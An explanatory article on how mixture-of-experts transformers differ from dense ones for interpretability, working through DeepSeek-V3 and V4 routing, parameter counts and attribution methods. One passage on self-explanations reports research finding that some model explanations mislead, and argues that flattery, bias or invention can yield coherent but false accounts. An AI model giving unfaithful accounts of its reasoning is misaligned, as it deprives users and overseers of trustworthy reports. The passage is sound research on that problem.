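# Mixture-of-experts and dense transformers: what the difference means for interpretability and for explaining outputs

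## Dense and mixture-of-experts transformers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word) is. Nearly all are transformers, a design from 2017, and transformers come in two main forms. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward parameters in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most feed-forward layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, selects only a few of them for each token.

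*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have become the dominant choice for scaling up language models. One example is DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose parameters the Chinese company DeepSeek has published. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation. Researchers disagree about whether it makes a model's outputs easier or harder to explain.

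### From text to the next token

A transformer first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, which in a large model is a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from the token's current vector, called its residual stream, and adds the update to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its account on this sum because it lets researchers examine how much each part contributed.

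A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It has several heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the current token's residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A kind of head called an induction head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and brings forward the word that followed it, "Sally".

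The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

The numbers in the middle, just after f, are the neurons. Each neuron has an input pattern that makes it active and a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Many recent models use a variant that multiplies the results of two input matrices together, but the neurons have the same role.

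After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-token answer takes 500 such runs, so most technical work on "explaining an output" explains why one token got a high logit at one position, rather than explaining the whole answer.

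### Putting experts in place of the feed-forward layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, E₁ to E_N. The router holds one learned vector per expert. It multiplies each of these with the token's vector x to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

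y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ is the gate weight of expert i, and it is zero for every expert outside the top k. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, trace this rule to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. During training, multiplying each expert's output by its gate weight gives the router a gradient to learn from, which the all-or-nothing choice of the top k does not provide.

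In a layer with four experts, k = 2, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer's output is therefore 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), and the other two experts don't run. Some models apply the softmax to the selected experts only, which makes the weights 0.73 and 0.27. The share of experts active per token, here one half, is the layer's routing sparsity, and a smaller share means a sparser model. Herbst and colleagues put it at 0.25 for Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

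The router's input is the residual stream, which already contains information that attention has brought in from other tokens, so the same word can use different experts in different sentences. Each MoE layer has its own router, and a token's route is the set of experts it uses at each layer. Some designs, including DeepSeek-V3, add a shared expert that processes every token regardless of what the router selects. DeepSeek-V3 also has its own rule for selecting experts.

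Attention stays dense in mixture-of-experts transformers, so every token still uses all the attention parameters. Some models also keep some of their feed-forward layers dense, and for a long time the most common pattern was to replace every second one with a mixture-of-experts layer. Fedus and colleagues mention an attempt to make attention's input projections sparse too, but it made training less stable. Dense attention limits how much routing could help interpretability, because routing doesn't directly help with explanations that run through attention heads, like the one about Aunt Sally.

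### More parameters, and the need for balance

MoE designs are attractive because adding experts adds parameters while the computation per token stays about the same. The most extreme model in the review by Fedus and colleagues had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per sparse layer, but needed only as much computation as a dense model with 2 billion parameters. A later model, Google's GLaM, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with 49% less computation per token. Every MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters used to process one token. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), MoE models can work with only 2–15% of their parameters active per input.

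An MoE model has to keep all its experts in memory, even though most are unused for any given token. It also performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. No single dense model is the natural comparison for an MoE model, because a researcher can match either its active size or its total size. The two choices can lead to different conclusions about readability as well as performance.

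Without a corrective, a mixture-of-experts model tends to end up using only a few of its experts. If one expert is slightly better early in training, the router sends it more tokens, so it improves further while the others stay undertrained. Uneven use also wastes hardware, since the experts sit on different chips and the layer has to wait for the busiest one. Most developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training objective. A common version multiplies the share of tokens each expert receives by the average probability the router gives it, then sums over the experts, which gives a low total when the experts are used evenly.

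The load-balancing term does not take meaning into account. A router that sent all French text to one expert would be easy for people to interpret, but it would incur a penalty on every batch with a lot of French. The review by Fedus and colleagues also describes Hash Layers, a method that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed random rule, without learning, and gets results competitive with learned routing. A model can therefore perform well even when its routing has no interpretable pattern, so good performance alone is not evidence that an expert has a function we can describe.

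### What counts as an explanation

People use the word "explanation" for several different products, and the architecture bears on only some of them. Token attribution asks which parts of the input mattered. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines it as a score for each input token, stating how much that token contributed to a single prediction. Component attribution puts the same question to the parts of the network: heads, neurons, layers, experts. A mechanistic explanation states what those parts compute. (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also discusses data attribution, which traces behaviour back to training examples.)

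In the Aunt Sally case, token attribution would give high scores to the earlier "Aunt" and "Sally". Component attribution would find that a particular head added most of the logit for "Sally". The mechanistic explanation is that this head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Only the mechanistic explanation would let anyone predict what the head does with "Uncle Bob". Similarly, we can know that expert 17 contributed heavily to an output without knowing what expert 17 does.

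Token attribution can be done without access to a model's internals. The simplest method deletes a token and measures how much the output's probability changes. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for models behind paid interfaces that return only text. It replaces a token with others close in meaning, samples many answers to both prompts, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than repeated answers to one prompt do. In one illustration, the answer to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. Other methods compute token scores from gradients or attention weights. These require internal access, which *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces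 do not give.

A user can also ask the model for its reasons, though researchers disagree about how far to trust the reply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model had to predict how the first would answer a slightly altered question, once with the first model's written explanation and once without. The explanations closed 11–37% of the gap between the predictor's unaided accuracy and a perfect score, and they helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. But 5–15% of them misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

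*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, and that flattery, bias or invention can produce a coherent but false account. Both positions can be right, because the test by Mayne and colleagues measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict behaviour, and an explanation can do that without recording what caused the behaviour.

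Both of these approaches work unchanged on dense and MoE models because they use only input and output text. Component attribution and mechanistic explanation, however, deal with a model's parts, and an MoE model has different parts from a dense one.

### Superposition

Those parts are hard to read mainly because neurons seldom stand for one thing. Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French", and they usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions. Representing more features than there are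 dimensions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since a reading of one feature includes a little of the others, but this does little harm because rare features seldom occur together.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but not the only one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features in perfectly separate directions also produce polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Finding that neurons are more monosemantic therefore does not by itself show that there is less superposition.

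The standard tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector. Researchers hope that each entry of z corresponds to one concept. Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, and their scores need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

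### Two opposed expectations

Two early arguments that MoE models are easier to interpret date from 2022. Fedus and colleagues made the practical argument that a researcher can read a short list of integers, the experts that a token used, instead of interpreting "possibly trillions of floating point numbers". Some examples were encouraging. Shazeer's team had found one expert that handled the article "a" and another that received synonyms of speed. In a later model, one expert fired mostly after tokens like "year", "billion" and "tonnes".

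They also listed reasons for caution. In the one model where researchers had compared the encoder, which reads the input, with the decoder, which writes the output, specialisation was clearer in the encoder. Most current language models have only a decoder. Lists of tokens also leave out the context that the router's input contains.

Elhage and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that MoE models would have less superposition than dense ones. Most neurons are useful only on certain inputs; a neuron for German, for example, isn't useful on French text. A dense model computes every neuron on every input, so it uses computation more efficiently if several rare features share a neuron. An MoE model can leave whole blocks of neurons switched off, so it can have far more neurons for the same computation. In the ideal case, where a model computes only the active neurons, splitting a polysemantic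 neuron into several dedicated ones would require no extra computation. Elhage and colleagues called that limit "likely too optimistic", since real experts switch on and off as blocks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) starts from the same idea, that a model could dedicate entire experts to particular combinations of features.

Lasy and colleagues instead expect the router to send unrelated topics to the same expert. A typical MoE layer has between 8 and 128 experts, far fewer than the topics, constructions and patterns in ordinary text, so each expert has to handle many of them. Features that seldom occur together interfere least, so an expert that combines anatomy with, say, contract law has less interference than one that combines anatomy with diseases. Also, when training batches are small and cover few subjects, load balancing pushes tokens from the same subject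 to different experts. On this account, routing is itself polysemantic. Knowing that expert 17 was active would then be about as informative as knowing that a polysemantic neuron fired, and the routing would need explaining in addition to whatever the expert computes. An MoE model also has many more neurons to catalogue than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token.

Elhage and colleagues make a prediction about neurons, while Lasy and colleagues make one about the selection of experts, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Both predictions could hold in the same model if the neurons inside its experts were easier to interpret but the selection of those experts was harder to explain.

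## The parameters behind one output of DeepSeek-V3

How much a list of selected experts can explain depends on how much of the model's computation those experts do. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Based on the published equations and sizes, a little over half of those 37 billion belong to experts that the router selected for that token. The model uses the rest for every token.

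### One token in one layer

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three have dense feed-forward networks, and the other 58 are MoE layers, each with a router, one shared expert and 256 routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. The residual stream is a vector of 7,168 numbers, and every expert has 2,048 neurons.

As in other MoE models, the router multiplies a token's vector x with a learned vector eᵢ for each routed expert. DeepSeek-V3 then uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax to turn the result into an affinity score:

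sᵢ = sigmoid(x · eᵢ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 applies it to each expert separately, so many experts can score highly at once, whereas in a softmax a rise in one expert's score lowers all the others.

The router then adds a bias bᵢ to each score. The bias belongs to the expert and is the same for every token. The eight experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ run, and the other 248 don't. For the gate weights, the router goes back to the scores without the bias and divides each by the sum over the eight selected experts:

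gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

The layer's output is the shared expert's output plus the weighted outputs of the eight:

y = E_shared(x) + 2.5 · Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

EasyDeL, an open-source library for running such models, uses the constant 2.5 in its configuration for DeepSeek-V3. The eight routed experts therefore have a combined weight of 2.5, or 0.31 each on average, while the shared expert always has a weight of 1.

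A layer with four routed experts and k = 2 shows what the bias does. If the products x · eᵢ are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, and without a bias the router would select experts 1 and 2. If expert 2 has a bias of −0.2 and expert 3 a bias of +0.1, the values used for selection become 0.88, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.27, so the router selects expert 3 instead of expert 2. The router still computes the gate weights from the original sigmoid values, so expert 3 gets a weight of 0.50 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.36.

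DeepSeek uses the bias to balance the load. After each training step, the training software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one. The amount was 0.001 for most of training, so biases as large as those in the example could grow from zero within 200 steps. This adjustment mostly replaces the load-balancing term that other developers add to the training objective. The biases are constant in the finished model, and an expert may run for a token partly because it received too few tokens during training, which complicates attribution.

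MoE Competition Docs' *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm* gives pseudocode for a further restriction, in which the router first chooses groups of experts and then picks the top experts within those groups. DeepSeek-V3 has eight groups of 32 experts and uses four of the groups per token. It ranks the groups by the sum of the two highest values in each, so an expert with a high score can be excluded because the other experts in its group scored poorly. The groups exist to limit traffic between servers, so the hardware layout affects which experts a token uses.

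Even with this restriction, a token can get any of about 70 trillion different sets of eight experts in a single layer. The route through the whole model is a list of 464 expert numbers, eight for each of 58 layers. Researchers will almost never see the same full route twice in different contexts, so they have to study experts one at a time or look for looser patterns. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in another. In total, DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 separate routed experts.

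### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three matrices, because DeepSeek uses the feed-forward variant with two input matrices. Each matrix has 7,168 × 2,048 entries, so an expert has 44 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 58 layers have 20.4 billion parameters in total. The same arithmetic gives the parameter counts for the other parts, using the published sizes of the attention matrices, the width of the three dense layers (18,432 neurons) and the vocabulary size (129,280 tokens).

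| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | All parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Feed-forward networks of the three dense layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input embedding | 0.9 | one row |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The totals agree with DeepSeek's own. In one version of the notes published with the weights on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, DeepSeek lists 671 billion parameters in total and 36.6 billion active, including 0.9 billion for the output matrix. In another version, it lists 36.7 billion active and says this includes the input embedding too, but that would bring the active count to 37.5 billion. Leaving the embedding out makes more sense, since the model looks up only one row of 7,168 numbers per token. The download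 is larger, at 685 billion parameters by DeepSeek's count, because the files also contain a module trained to predict one token further ahead, which the model doesn't need to generate text.

The count also holds for DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model from January 2025, whose configuration on Hugging Face lists the same layer sizes.

Routed experts hold 97% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters but only 56% of the parameters active for a given token. The other 16.2 billion active parameters are the same for every token. Most of them are in attention, which accounts for almost a third of all active parameters. A complete record of the token's route would therefore leave out 44% of the parameters that processed it, and explaining what those parameters did poses the same problem as in a dense model.

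The record narrows the search through the routed parameters from 654 billion to 20 billion. It also reduces the number of neurons to examine. In each MoE layer, a token passes through nine experts, counting the shared one, and each expert has 2,048 neurons. The total is 18,432, exactly the width of the dense layers, so every layer applies that many feed-forward neurons to a token. Over the whole model, that is 1.1 million of 30.6 million neurons. Someone explaining one token's computation could ignore the other 96%, but a catalogue of what all the neurons do would still have to cover all 30.6 million.

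### From one token to a whole answer

The next token goes through the same layers, but usually with a different selection of experts, so the number of experts involved grows with the length of the text. A simple model gives an idea of how fast. If every expert were equally likely to run, and each token's selection were independent of the others, then an expert would have a chance of 8/256, or 1/32, of running for any one token. The expected share of a layer's routed experts that have run at least once after n tokens would be:

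1 − (31/32)ⁿ

This gives 3% for one token, 47% for 20 tokens and 96% for 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, practically every expert in the layer would have run.

Real routing is less even, and the router sends many more tokens to some experts than to others. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) addresses this problem in software that serves DeepSeek-style models to users. One of its two remedies spreads tokens over copies of experts. Balanced training doesn't prevent the imbalance, because it aims for an even load over large batches of mixed text, and one user's text may be all Python or all Portuguese.

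Uneven use always lowers the expected share of experts used. If half of a layer's experts got 90% of the selections, the expected share would be 40% rather than 47% after 20 tokens, and 73% rather than 96% after 100 tokens, but it would still reach 98% after 500 tokens. The share would grow even more slowly if the router chose similar experts for neighbouring tokens. DeepSeek's training also includes a small penalty for very uneven use of experts within a single text, which mildly discourages such concentration. A long answer would stay within a small part of the model only if the router avoided most experts almost completely.

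The prompt also adds to the total, because its tokens pass through the experts before the model produces any output, and prompts are often longer than 100 tokens.

A single output token depends on more experts than those in its own route. Suppose the model is predicting the token after position 100. Attention in layer 30 reads from the residual streams of positions 1 to 99, and experts in earlier layers have already written to those streams. If an expert in layer 12 ran for the word "not" at position 40 but never ran at position 100, its output can still affect the prediction through attention. Layer 61 is the only layer where the prediction depends solely on the experts that ran at position 100, because no later attention block can read what the last layer wrote at other positions.

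The figure of 37 billion therefore reflects the computation needed to process one more token when the results for earlier tokens are already in memory, not the number of parameters that influenced the output. Under the uniform model, with 100 tokens of context, around 96% of the routed experts in every MoE layer but the last could have influenced the prediction. Many of these influences will be tiny, but finding out which ones requires measurement, as it does in a dense model.

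### DeepSeek-V4 and experts chosen by token number

DeepSeek has since replaced V3 with a larger and sparser design. According to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026), DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, with its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and V4-Flash with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

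V4-Pro keeps V3's 61 layers and its vector of 7,168 numbers, but each layer has 384 routed experts of 3,072 neurons, and only six of them run for each token. V4-Flash has 43 layers, each with 256 smaller routed experts, and also runs six per token. Both models keep one shared expert per layer. Each expert in V4-Pro has 66 million parameters, so its routed experts contribute 24 billion of its 49 billion active parameters. In V4-Flash they contribute 6.5 billion of 13 billion. V4 selects a smaller share of its experts than V3 did, but about half of its active parameters are the same for every token, compared with 44% in V3.

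V4's selection rule is nearly the same. It keeps the bias but drops the limit on groups, so a high-scoring expert can no longer be excluded because of the other experts in its group. It also replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative inputs and keeps rising for positive ones.

Unlike the later layers, the first three are dense in V3 and are MoE layers with hash routing in V4. A fixed table assigns six experts to each token ID, the number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. In a given layer, the same token therefore always goes to the same six experts, whatever the context. This is the Hash Layers approach described in the review by Fedus and colleagues.

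In these layers, anyone with the weights can look up which experts will run before running the model. But the selection can't show how the model interpreted the text, because it depends only on the token. "Bank" gets the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. If the table spreads the vocabulary evenly, each expert in V4-Pro handles about 2,000 entries, which need not have anything in common. A text also reaches new experts more slowly in the hashed layers than in the learned ones, because a repeated token always goes to the same experts. A text of 100 tokens, 60 of them distinct, would reach about 61% of V4-Pro's experts in a hashed layer.

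The experts and their gate weights are still learned. According to the documentation for FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for running language models, the software looks up the six experts in the table and then computes their gate weights from the router's scores. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that only the choice of experts is static. Since the router's scores depend on the context, one of the six experts for "bank" can get more weight near "river" and another near "loan". Any information about meaning in the routing of these layers has to be in the gate weights, so a record that lists only expert numbers would miss it.

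V4 also changes the residual stream, which makes it harder to split an output into contributions from layers. V3 simply adds each layer's output to one running vector. V4 keeps four vectors per token, and each block of each layer updates them by this rule:

X_new = B X + C F(A X)

X is the stack of four vectors, and F is the attention or feed-forward block. A combines the four vectors into the single vector that the block receives, C distributes the block's output over the four, and B mixes the old vectors with each other. All three depend partly on the input. B has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps the signal from growing uncontrollably over many layers. The output of an early expert passes through the B of every later block before it reaches the logits. A researcher can still write the final vectors as a sum, but each term includes a chain of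 mixing matrices that changes from one text to the next.

### Other open models

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B selects two of eight large experts, each as big as the whole feed-forward network of the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts in almost every layer, according to Deng. The table compares these models with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Its last two columns assume uniform, independent routing for each MoE design, so they are upper estimates for learned routing. For V4, they leave out the hashed layers.

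| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts used per layer | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts reached after 20 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | none | none | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 2 of 8 | 0 | over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 1 | 47% | 96% |
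| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 | 1 | 38% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 1 | 27% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 2 | 30% | 84% |

For a short answer, the newer models leave more of each layer unused. In Mixtral, 20 tokens are enough to involve practically every expert, so we learn almost nothing from knowing that an expert ran during an answer. In V4-Pro, about three quarters of a layer's experts would still be idle after 20 tokens. By 500 tokens, all the MoE models in the table would have used more than 99% of their experts.

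DeepSeek-V3 uses about an eleventh as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so someone following one token through the layers has fewer parameters to examine. But it has two thirds more in total, which makes it the larger model for someone trying to understand everything it might do.

Kimi K3 compresses a token's vector before the routed experts receive it, so that they can work in a smaller space. Unlike the expert neurons in Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, the neurons in these experts don't read the residual stream directly, so a description of what activates one of them has to take the compression into account.

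## What attribution can say when a router chooses the experts

A route shows which experts ran for a token, but not how much each contributed to the output. A simple formula gives one kind of contribution, an expert's direct effect on a single logit. The formula treats the route as fixed, but a small change to the text or to an earlier layer can change the route. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which don't capture these changes of route.

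### An expert's direct share of a logit

Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token. It is the sum of all the blocks' outputs, and an MoE layer's output is a sum over the experts that ran. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that the block-by-block sum held in two Granite MoE models with an error of about 10⁻⁷, just as in dense models.

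The model then normalises r and multiplies it by the output matrix. DeepSeek-V3's normalisation divides r by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Because ρ depends on all of r at once, the logit isn't strictly a sum of separate contributions. The usual remedy is to treat ρ as a constant, with the value it had in the actual run. The logit of a target token is then r · w, where the vector w combines the token's row of the output matrix, the learned constants and the factor 1/ρ. Since r is a sum, r · w is one too, with a term for every component. An expert's term in DeepSeek-V3 is:

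share(i) = 2.5 · gᵢ · (Eᵢ(x) · w)

This is direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as projecting the output of a single layer or head into the vocabulary space. The related logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the network. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read.

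For one token, a DeepSeek-V3 logit splits into 587 terms: the starting vector, 61 attention blocks, three dense feed-forward networks, 58 shared experts and 464 routed experts. The other 14,384 routed experts contribute exactly zero because their gate weights are zero. A researcher can divide the neurons of a dense feed-forward layer into groups whose contributions also add up, but with the smooth activation functions of current models, hardly any neuron, let alone a whole group, has an output of exactly zero.

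The formula also shows why gate weights alone are a poor measure of an expert's contribution. An expert can have a large gate weight and a short output vector, as *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) found in practice. That paper therefore ranks experts by gate weight times the length of the output vector, which is an upper limit on what the expert can add. But a long output vector adds nothing to a logit if it is perpendicular to w.

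Herbst and colleagues used direct shares to test their labels for 30 experts in OLMoE, a small open MoE model. For each expert, they had a language model write 20 sentences containing a trigger word and a target word, such as "the" and "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target's logit. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert and that its share was positive. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which made its share zero by definition. The experiment is better evidence that the routing fits the labels than that the experts caused the predictions.

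A direct share measures only what a component adds directly to the final sum. An expert in layer 12 also changes what layers 13 to 61 compute, and experts at earlier token positions can affect the prediction only through attention. Direct shares leave out both effects, in dense models as well. Attribution graphs are meant to include these effects by following them from layer to layer.

### Removing an expert, with a frozen or a live route

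Another way to measure an expert's contribution is to remove it and see how the logit changes. If the route is frozen, the other selected experts stay the same and nothing replaces the removed one. If the route is live, the router chooses again, so another expert can take its place.

Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, with affinities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58. Only the top two run, and each one's gate weight is its affinity divided by the sum of both affinities, as in DeepSeek-V3 but without the scaling factor of 2.5. With a weight of 1, the experts would change the target logit by +1, +2 and −3. The weights of A and B are 0.57 and 0.43, so the logit is 0.57 · 1 + 0.43 · 2 = 1.43, if we ignore the rest of the model.

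If the route is frozen, removing B lowers the logit by B's direct share, 0.86. If the route is live, the router selects C instead, A and C have weights of 0.58 and 0.42, and the logit falls by 2.11 to −0.68. If the software keeps C out but rescales A's weight to 1, the logit falls by only 0.43, to 1. A claim that an expert "contributed 0.86" is therefore incomplete without a description of what happened to the route and the gate weights.

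Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, specify that they freeze the route and leave the other gate weights unchanged. They gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the gap between the logits of the true answer, "Virginia", and a false one, "Milan". Adding noise to the subject's embedding reduced the gap. They then restored the noise-free output of a whole MoE layer, or of one expert, at the last position.

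In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the whole layer's output widened the gap again by 0.90 logit units on average. The output of expert 69 alone widened it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than other active experts in the layer. In layer 19 of Mixtral, the whole layer widened the gap by 0.46, but the expert that had looked most promising in a first set of prompts widened it by only 0.10, less than the other active experts. The two experts that the router had selected together widened it by 0.30 more than random pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that restoring an answer through an MoE layer doesn't mean that one expert is responsible. Because they froze the routing, their results also don't measure what Qwen would do without expert 69, since the router would then select a replacement.

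A frozen route shows what B's output added to this logit, while a live route shows what the model would have computed if B had not been available. Explaining an output requires the frozen route, but anyone planning to delete B needs the live one, because the router will keep choosing experts after the deletion. Pruning methods don't always make this distinction. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) estimates the damage from removing an expert with a first-order approximation of setting its output to zero, which is a frozen-route measure. *What Gets Activated* (2026) changes an expert's routing score by 1 and records how much the output changes. That change can reflect both new gate weights and a new selection of experts.

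### Why gradients miss the choice

Removing experts one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the logit changes when some quantity inside the model changes slightly. Training software computes all of these gradients in a single backward pass.

Gradients pass through the gate weights of the selected experts. In the example, let L be the logit, eⱼ the effect of expert j at full weight, and S the sum of the selected affinities, 1.40. The gradient with respect to a selected expert's affinity is:

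∂L/∂sⱼ = (eⱼ − L) / S

For B, the gradient is (2 − 1.43) / 1.40, or 0.41. For A it is −0.31, so a slightly higher affinity for A would lower the logit, even though A's own share is positive. The gate weights must sum to one, so raising A's weight lowers B's, and B adds more to the logit per unit of weight. For C the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in C's affinity does not change which experts are selected.

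If B's affinity falls by 0.03, the gradient predicts that the logit will fall by 0.03 · 0.41, or about 0.012. But that puts B's affinity at 0.57, below C's 0.58, so the router selects C instead and the logit actually falls by 2.11. The gradient's prediction is too small by a factor of more than 170. The gradient correctly describes how the logit responds while A and B both run, but it contains no information about the switch to C.

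A load-balancing bias can have the same effect, even though DeepSeek (2024) uses it only to select experts, not to compute gate weights. A bias of 0.03 on C raises its selection value to 0.61, above B's 0.60, so the router selects A and C, and the logit is again −0.68. The prompt is the same with or without the bias, so a method that divides the logit among the input tokens can't show that the bias determined which experts were selected.

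How close a token is to switching experts depends on the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half that gap. In the example the gap is 0.02, so the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than 0.01. This rule also works for DeepSeek-V3's biased scores, as long as the same groups of experts stay eligible.

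The jump is usually smaller in a model that runs eight experts, because each of them has less weight. When two experts tie at the threshold and there is no bias, the jump equals the gate weight either would receive times the difference between their effects. In the example, that weight is about 0.42. If the layer had six more experts identical to A and ran eight instead of two, B's weight would be only 0.10, and replacing B with C would cause a drop of 0.47 instead of 2.11. B's direct share would shrink to 0.19, so the live-route drop would still be about two and a half times the frozen-route drop. A model with hundreds of experts is also likely to have more of them close to the threshold, and it has a router in nearly every layer, so we should expect small jumps to be common.

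This reasoning assumes that only one expert changes at a time. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) justify this assumption mathematically for ordinary top-k routing in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. The router's possible inputs divide into regions, each with a fixed set of selected experts, and the layer's output is smooth within a region. They prove that an input drifting at random will eventually leave its region, almost surely at a point where exactly two experts are tied. Real inputs don't drift at random, but a tie among three or more experts would still require a coincidence.

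DeepSeek-V3 is an exception because its router selects experts only from the four top-ranked groups. When the fourth- and fifth-ranked groups change places, all the selected experts in the group that was fourth drop out together. V4 no longer has this limit, so its learned routers change one expert at a time.

Tran Huu and colleagues also propose removing the jumps in the output by blending in experts whose scores are close to the threshold. Gradients would then reflect the switch, but they would explain the modified model rather than the original.

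### How one change spreads to later routers

Replacing an expert in one layer changes the vector that every later router receives. In DeepSeek-V3, a change in the first MoE layer reaches 57 more routers at the same position. If each had an independent 5% chance of changing its selection, at least one would do so 95% of the time. The real chance varies by token. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that an error of the same size can alter the selection for a token near the routing boundary and leave it intact for a token far from it.

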